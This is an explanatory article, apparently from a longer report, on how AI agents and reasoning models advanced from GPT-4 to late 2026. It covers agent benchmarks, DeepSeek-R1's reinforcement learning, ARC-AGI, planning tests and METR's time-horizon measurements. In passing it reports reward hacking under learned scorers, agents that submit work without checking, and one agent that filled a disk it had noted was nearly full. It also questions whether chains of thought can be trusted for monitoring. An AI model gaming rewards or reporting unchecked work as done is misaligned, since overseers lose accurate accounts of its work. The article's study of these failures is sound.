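The dispute is hard to settle beyond this point because Aschenbrenner counts missing training among the obstacles that hobbled GPT-4. If training a model to correct its mistakes counts as removing an obstacle, then "GPT-4 was hobbled" and "GPT-4 lacked the ability to correct its mistakes" can describe the same facts. Later models improved enormously after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. That supports Aschenbrenner's forecast that the gap would close quickly, and it also suggests that the critics were largely right about GPT-4 itself, since the skill had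 to be trained in. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its API in October 2026, so outsiders can no longer test it in a modern scaffold.

The comparison with a high-school student is the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's argument. It fits GPT-4's exam results well, but a student with those results could also find a number on a government website, which GPT-4 with tools usually couldn't.

### The same tests in 2026

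Newer agents have beaten nearly all of these scores. On GAIA, *Long Term Memory* (2024) reports 40.5% for a system that combined GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, with a web browser and other tools. A year later, the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but only on the 165 questions whose answers are public, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, reached 58.1% on WebArena in January 2025. By the end of that year, leading models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that programmers had checked for fairness.

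Code that passes the tests is often not good enough for a project to accept. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written repairs for three of the projects in SWE-bench. They would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests. That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human repairs that the projects had accepted. Some of the AI repairs failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others were just poorly written. Many of the rejected repairs might have been easy to fix, but the agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would. Still, an agent that scores 80% on the benchmark can't necessarily do 80% of such work unsupervised.

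Agents have improved similarly at using an ordinary computer. When OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks, appeared in 2024, the best agent used GPT-4 and completed 12% of them, while people completed 72%. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version. In response, XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) introduced 108 much longer tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*. These take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original tasks. In one, the agent has to file a travel expense claim by following a guide, matching emailed receipts with bank charges, and finding an employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email changes what it should claim, and it can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

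| Model, June 2026 | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison fully completed a task that takes more than 163 minutes. The 108 tasks are divided among several lengths, so few are in the longest group, and the true success rate there could be low rather than zero. Assuming a completed task earns full marks, the tasks that Opus 4.8 failed to complete earned about 43% on average, so most were not near misses.

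These models are no longer the newest, since OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and their scores date from June. They are far more capable than GPT-4 and rarely have trouble with clicking, typing or writing code. Yet they fail in ways that anyone who tried AutoGPT would recognize. They drop instructions, miss messages that arrive while they work, guess when they should ask, and skip the final check. Across the models studied, less than 7% of their activity went into recovering from mistakes and repairing them. During an audio-mixing task, one agent noted that the computer had only 398 megabytes free, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

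## Models trained to reason, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the full o1 solved 74.4% of the problems on AIME, a US exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from earlier that year, solved 9.3%. On MMLU, the 57-subject test that had made GPT-4 look strong, o1 scored only three or four points higher than GPT-4o. Human judges didn't prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks.

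OpenAI said reinforcement learning had taught o1 to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when one wasn't working. It published few other details and hid the raw chains of thought from users. The best public account of such training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

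Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe two models. For the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the team took a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and gave it no human examples of reasoning to imitate. Training repeated these steps:

1. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer or a coding problem with test cases.
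2. It writes 16 separate responses, each with a chain of thought followed by a final answer.
3. The program rewards each response for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
4. A formula compares each response with the other 15.
5. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable.

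The comparison in step 4 gives response i an "advantage"

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one response is wrong, its advantage is −3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to compare, and the question teaches the model nothing about getting the answer. The method therefore depends on questions that the model already gets right some of the time.

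The reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning. If a response reaches the right answer after a false start and a correction, the update makes the whole response more probable, including the correction. The model therefore gets practice at repairing its own failed attempts, which published text mostly does not provide.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and the model generated about 5.3 million responses in all. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers. The responses also grew much longer, although the team did not reward length. Part of this growth came from a change after step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and length jumped.

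Guo's team highlights an "aha moment" from partway through training. While solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, the model squared both sides twice, reached an equation in x⁴, then wrote "Wait, wait" and started again. The algebra in the published excerpt is correct up to that point, and the new attempt begins with the same squaring step. The excerpt therefore shows that the model had learned to stop and reconsider, but not that it had found an error.

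R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the team alternated reinforcement learning with training on examples. One stage used about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Scores from each stage show the gains in mathematics separately from those on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's.

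| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| New start: a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Further examples, including ordinary writing | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Final reinforcement learning, including human-style preferences | 79.8% | 87.6% |

A model could evidently be excellent at competition mathematics while writing answers that few readers would choose. GPT-3 had been closer to the reverse.

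The final stage also exposed the method's main limit, which is that no program can check whether a piece of writing is good. DeepSeek used a second model to score writing instead. Guo and colleagues found that too much training against such a score leads to reward hacking, in which the model finds ways to score well without giving better answers, so they used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Checking each attempt at a software engineering task took so long that the team did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek's ordinary model.

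### How this differs from the scaling behind GPT-4

Pre-training gives a model feedback on every token of human text, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning gave it one reward for each of 5.3 million responses it wrote itself. Such limited feedback can have such a large effect only because the base model already contains most of the necessary knowledge. R1-Zero and the finished R1 both scored about 30% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, so the later stages added little knowledge of that kind.

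Reasoning models also differ from GPT-4 in how much computing they do for each question. GPT-4 normally wrote about as much working for a hard question as for an easy one. A reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and each one requires another pass through the network. OpenAI found that o1's AIME accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and also with the logarithm of the computing power used for answering. GPT-4's developers could lower its loss with a bigger training run, but with o1, users could also get better answers after training had finished by paying for more computing per question.

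These gains were largest where answers are easy to check. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the contest limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, in the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The model could often write a successful program but couldn't reliably select it from its other attempts.

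### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI to test whether a system can solve puzzles unlike any it has seen, where knowing more facts hardly helps. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. The models improved far less on this test than on exams over those four years, even though simple programs that tried many possible rules had scored up to 50% on it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that o1 made only modest progress.

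In December 2024 OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that weren't public, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
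| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per attempt (total tokens divided by the number of attempts). The more expensive setting used the extra money for more attempts rather than longer reasoning, and scored 12 points higher. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

The jump from GPT-4o is harder to interpret because OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company could test a version that hadn't been trained on them. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different model, which adds to the difficulty.

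Chollet's explanation resembles Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval. In Chollet's view, a language model stores millions of small programs absorbed from human text, and a prompt retrieves one for the model to apply. GPT-4 could therefore be skilled at any familiar task and still fail at a simple new one, because it couldn't combine its programs into a new one while answering. Chollet argued that o3 could do this by searching among possible chains of thought, and wrote: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

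The scores support the last claim well, at least for computing power spent on pre-training. Chollet's account of the mechanism was openly speculative, and DeepSeek's work soon made parts of it look unnecessary. He supposed that a separate model guided o3's search and that o3's training relied on chains of thought labelled by experts. R1-Zero does without both, writing a single chain and abandoning bad approaches within it. Chollet also wrote that o3 proved "architecture is everything", but R1-Zero has the same architecture as its base model and differs only in its parameters, which further training changed.

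Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the contest that ended in December 2026, less than two years after the benchmark's release, the winning system scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The rules required systems to run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model and four graphics cards. Its agents write ordinary computer programs to transform the grids, then run them to see whether they work. Chollet had said o3 lacked this kind of check.

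ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, comes closer to testing planning. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and find a series of actions that reaches the goal. ARC Prize tests models with a standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes a model writes. It also tests them with scaffolds adapted to a company's models, which also preserve the models' earlier reasoning between moves.

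| Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, and the others from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used this to plan its moves.

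The gap between the two columns is due to memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far better once the software kept its reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories. The standard scaffold is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapted one is better evidence of what the models can do.

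### o1 on the Blocksworld tests

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview on their own planning problems within weeks of its release. It solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, compared with about a third for GPT-4. When the names in the problems were replaced, it solved 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings, while GPT-4 had solved almost none of either kind.

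The group accepted this as a large advance but listed reasons for caution. On Blocksworld problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview's score fell to about 24%. When the group altered problems so that no plan could work, o1-preview identified 27% of them as unsolvable and gave useless plans for 54%. Running o1-preview cost more than $40 per hundred problems, while a conventional planner solved every one in a fraction of a second.

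Kambhampati's group said this did not refute its claim that language models can't plan, because the claim had been about models that only predict text, and it regarded o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model". That is consistent with what the group had written, and reinforcement learning on outcomes is a real change from next-token training. But R1-Zero shows that little separates the two kinds, since it still produces one token after another and has no added planner or checker when it answers.

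*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine models on 93 problems from past planning competitions. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, each solved 63.4%. Without that mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.1%, only five fewer problems. The prompt asked every model to explain its approach and justify each action, so Claude could do some reasoning in its ordinary mode too.

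All the models did well at stacking blocks and running a lift, and badly at mixing drinks and tidying a house, where objects block one another. The competition problems dated from 2000 to 2014, so the models might have seen solutions to them. Goebel and Zips couldn't tell whether the successes came from reasoning or recall.

### 360 new planning problems

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) dealt with this by generating 45 new problems for each of eight kinds of planning task from a 2023 competition, including Blocksworld, Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid) and scheduling a lift. Many were far larger than the problems in PlanBench. The largest new Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

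Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, the formal language planning programs use, with two solved examples from other kinds of task. It had one attempt and no tools. VAL, which had also checked GPT-4's plans, checked every answer. The team gave the same problems to three conventional planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, with 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory for each. The last two had won parts of the 2023 competition. In the obfuscated version, random strings replaced every name.

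| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa's team didn't test GPT-4. GPT-4.1 is a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released two years after GPT-4, so GPT-4 would probably have solved very few of these problems. The team attributes the large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to training for reasoning. They are probably right, but OpenAI also changed other things between those models, and the team didn't test any model before and after such training.

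Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, is too small to mean much. It solved more problems than the planner in four kinds of task and fewer in the other four, so a different choice of tasks could have reversed the order. It was strongest where a plan repeats a short pattern. It solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, against the planner's 30, but only 16 of the 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, against the planner's 31.

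The comparison with GPT-4's generation is much clearer. Some of the valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. A system that could never recover from an error would need 99.96% accuracy per step to have a 50% chance of completing a plan that long. Such output had seemed out of reach under LeCun's argument about compounding error.

Replacing familiar names with random strings reduced every reasoning model's score, by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model. Gemini compensated partly by writing many more tokens on the obfuscated problems, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

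However, Gemini's chains of thought can be inspected, and they show that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized the disguised task, for example identifying Sokoban from rules about pushing things around a grid. It did this consistently for four kinds of task and never for the other four. Recognizing a task could have let it use remembered strategies, which would make the disguised tasks a weaker test than they appear.

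However, the scores don't show much benefit from recognition. The model's total fell by seven problems both on the four kinds of task it recognized, from 104 to 97, and on the four it didn't, from 141 to 134. If it had been relying on recall, its total should have fallen more on the unrecognized tasks.

In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write a single Python program to solve every problem of a given kind, instead of a separate plan for each. Surprisingly, the programs sometimes worked better when the models had seen the rules only in meaningless symbols. The surrounding software allowed only legal moves, which removed one common source of failure. The team calls for more experiments before anyone draws conclusions.

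Conventional planners still have two advantages. They typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory to run. They are also clearly ahead when the task is to find the shortest plan, whereas Corrêa's team accepted any valid plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often wasted moves by putting every block on the table and rebuilding the stacks from there.

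### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail abruptly once a problem becomes complex enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could control. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves.

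Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, but reasoning models were clearly ahead on medium ones. Both kinds scored zero on large puzzles. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed completely, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen published a reply within days, naming Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. He later described it as a joke that had got out of hand and admitted that it contained mistakes, but it made two serious points. The first was that the longest solutions wouldn't fit within the models' limit of about 64,000 tokens. The second was that Apple's team had counted the models' answers as failures on river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about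 who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three.

The second point is simply correct. The first explains less than it seems to. If each move takes about ten tokens, the output for different numbers of discs is:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 330,000 |

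The limit rules out solutions for 15 discs, but the models were already failing at ten. A replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in July 2025 supported both sides in part. Models still struggled at around eight discs, even when they could give the solution in stages, but they succeeded on solvable river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

Lawsen also showed that models could write a short program that prints the whole solution for 15 discs. That program is in many textbooks, so this is mainly evidence that the models knew the method. Apple's test measured whether a model could carry out the method by hand for thousands of moves without an error. Neither task is quite planning, because someone who knows the Tower of Hanoi procedure never has to choose between moves. Apple's team found a real limit on reliable execution in models from early 2025, but the paper's title claimed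 much more. GPT-5, which produced the 1,729-step plan, was released two months after the paper.

### What the written reasoning shows

Kambhampati's group has argued since 2025 that a chain of thought should not be read as a record of how the model reached its answer. In one experiment, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to find routes through mazes, writing out the steps of a standard search program before each answer. The networks often gave a correct route after search steps that were wrong. The team then trained other networks on steps taken from unrelated mazes. These did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

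So intermediate text can help a network even if it makes no sense as reasoning. But these networks were tiny, and they learned by imitating a program, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces whatever text led to right answers. Wei's team at Google had found in 2022 that rows of dots did not improve a large language model's performance, so the content of the text matters in some settings.

Kambhampati reviewed the DeepSeek paper for *Nature* and praised the company's openness, but told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, that it was premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models. DeepSeek's evidence doesn't settle this, because the reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was valid, and a "Wait" with no correction after it would be expected if the word had simply become more common in successful responses.

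The dispute doesn't affect the planning scores, because VAL checks only the plan, not the text before it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 obfuscated plans are valid whatever its chain of thought represents. The dispute matters more for people who want to monitor a model by reading its reasoning, or who treat Gemini's apparent recognition of a task as proof of how it solved it.

### New ability, or better use of an old one

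Guo and colleagues concluded that base models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that reinforcement learning brings it out. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested a strong form of this idea. They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often solved more problems when both had a few hundred.

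If a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. Training that raised the rate to 80% would greatly improve the model's score on a single attempt but add less than one percentage point to its chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Yue's team concluded that reinforcement learning makes models sample their existing solutions more efficiently, and that it can also narrow the range of solutions they find.

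With many attempts, a model can also succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Luck isn't the whole explanation, though. Yue's team read some of the successful solutions to hard problems and found at least one with valid reasoning for most of those problems.

Researchers at Nvidia reached a different result the following month, after training a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that its base model never solved at any number of attempts the researchers tested. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, and smaller in mathematics, where it was already strong. The two studies are compatible if short training mostly improves skills the model already has from pre-training, while long training on unfamiliar tasks can teach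 it to combine those skills in new ways.

The distinction may matter less for planning than it sounds. A system that finds a valid plan once in 50 tries, and can't tell which one it is, needs a checker like VAL, as GPT-4 did. If it finds a valid plan on most tries, it can work without a checker for a while, though how long it can do so before something goes wrong has to be measured separately.

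## Measuring autonomy by the length of tasks

A model that plans well on puzzles may still be unable to work for long without help. In March 2025 METR, whose team had tested GPT-4's autonomy before its release, proposed a way to measure how long a task an agent can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a short version of METR's paper, explains that METR chose this measure because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step.

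### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or two and the longest about 30 hours.

| Time for a human expert | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
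| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the longer tasks, using the same tools as the agents and earning bonuses for speed. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeeded in 20, 30 and 90 minutes, the length is the cube root of 20 × 30 × 90, or about 38 minutes. An ordinary average would give more weight to the slow attempt and come to 47 minutes. The team estimated the length of 21 tasks for which it had no usable human times.

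Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. The team fitted a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is 50%.

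The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Setting p to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. If β is 1, t = h/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be 14.75 minutes if β were 1. Kwa and colleagues report about 15 minutes, so β must have been close to 1 for this model.

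With β at 1, Claude would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 36 seconds, and would complete 11% of eight-hour tasks. METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

### GPT-4's five minutes

METR's original series, set beside scores on the 57-subject MMLU test, shows how little autonomy went with GPT-4's exam results.

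| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | under 1 second | 32.4%, after fine-tuning |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | 43.9% |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 86.4% |

The first three horizons depend almost entirely on single-step questions, such as picking a file from a list. GPT-3 failed every task that takes a person more than a minute. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the team tested the nearest models still available. The horizon grew about 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it started so low that GPT-4's was still under ten minutes, the length at which the team judged that tasks start to resemble the easiest meaningful step of a real software project.

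GPT-4's five-minute time horizon is mostly consistent with its pass on the two-day bar exam, because much of the exam consists of short, separate questions. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could work on them in parallel. The multiple-choice half of the bar exam gives candidates six hours for 200 questions, so under METR's rule it is a two-minute task done 200 times.

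GPT-4 also passed the exam's performance test, which is better evidence of ability on long tasks because it allows 90 minutes for a single legal document. But the model gets all the material at the start, whereas in most of METR's longer tasks an agent has to run commands and respond to the results.

GPT-4 was bad at responding to the results of its actions. Kwa's team read 31 failed attempts by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and identified the main cause of each failure.

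| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up early, or submitting without checking | 8 | 16 |
| A mistake in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| An unworkable plan or the wrong tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

An unworkable plan was the main cause of only 4 of GPT-4's 31 failures. On these tasks, poor planning seems to have hurt GPT-4 less than failing to try something else when an action didn't work. The categories are rough, since an agent that keeps repeating a command also has a flawed plan. And o1's failures came from harder tasks than GPT-4's, because o1 completed more of the easy ones.

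### From one hour to a working week

Kwa's team plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The endpoints give roughly the same rate. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet six years later, which is nearly 11 doublings, or one every 6.7 months.

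In January 2026 METR enlarged the test to 228 tasks with *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On the new version, GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
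| o3 (April 2025) | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the rest come from METR's January release. With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the difficulty of the new tasks is distributed slightly differently.

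The widening intervals show that the test had too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. Opus 4.6 succeeded at most of the tasks, so the estimate of its horizon depended on a few very long ones, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Forecasts also fell behind. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought the software forecasts were much too conservative.

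METR published a longer test on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it added tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse than people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

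The horizon grows about tenfold in a year if it doubles every 3.6 months, and a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months. A 50% horizon of one 40-hour working week would be nearly 700 times GPT-4's.

### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a 40-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

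The figure also does not apply to every kind of work. METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

The people METR timed were also new to each task, and people who already know a project work much faster. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. An agent with an eight-hour horizon is therefore far from being able to do an experienced employee's full day of work. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have no automatic scoring.

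The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average over tasks, and the rate on any single task can be very different. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon as METR first measured it, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails such a task may well fail again on another run.

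### Objections to the scale

METR's curve treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's data for 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then used a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t).

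Here α is a model's ability, and f converts the length of a task into its difficulty. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found it close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's collection is, on average, hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one.

Suppose a model completes 50% of 3-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks. Its horizon is 3 minutes. A slightly better model that completes 55% and 50% has a horizon of 30 minutes, a tenfold rise for a gain of five percentage points. A rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also tenfold but represents far more progress.

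GPT-4's horizon lies in the flat stretch, so the difference between 3.5 minutes and 5.4, or even 15, may reflect very little difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some models of that era fall outside METR's confidence intervals, but they don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted ability without converting it into minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. METR's chart seems to be a good record of ability at these tasks, even where its minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the line could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than a day, which now matters for the newest models.

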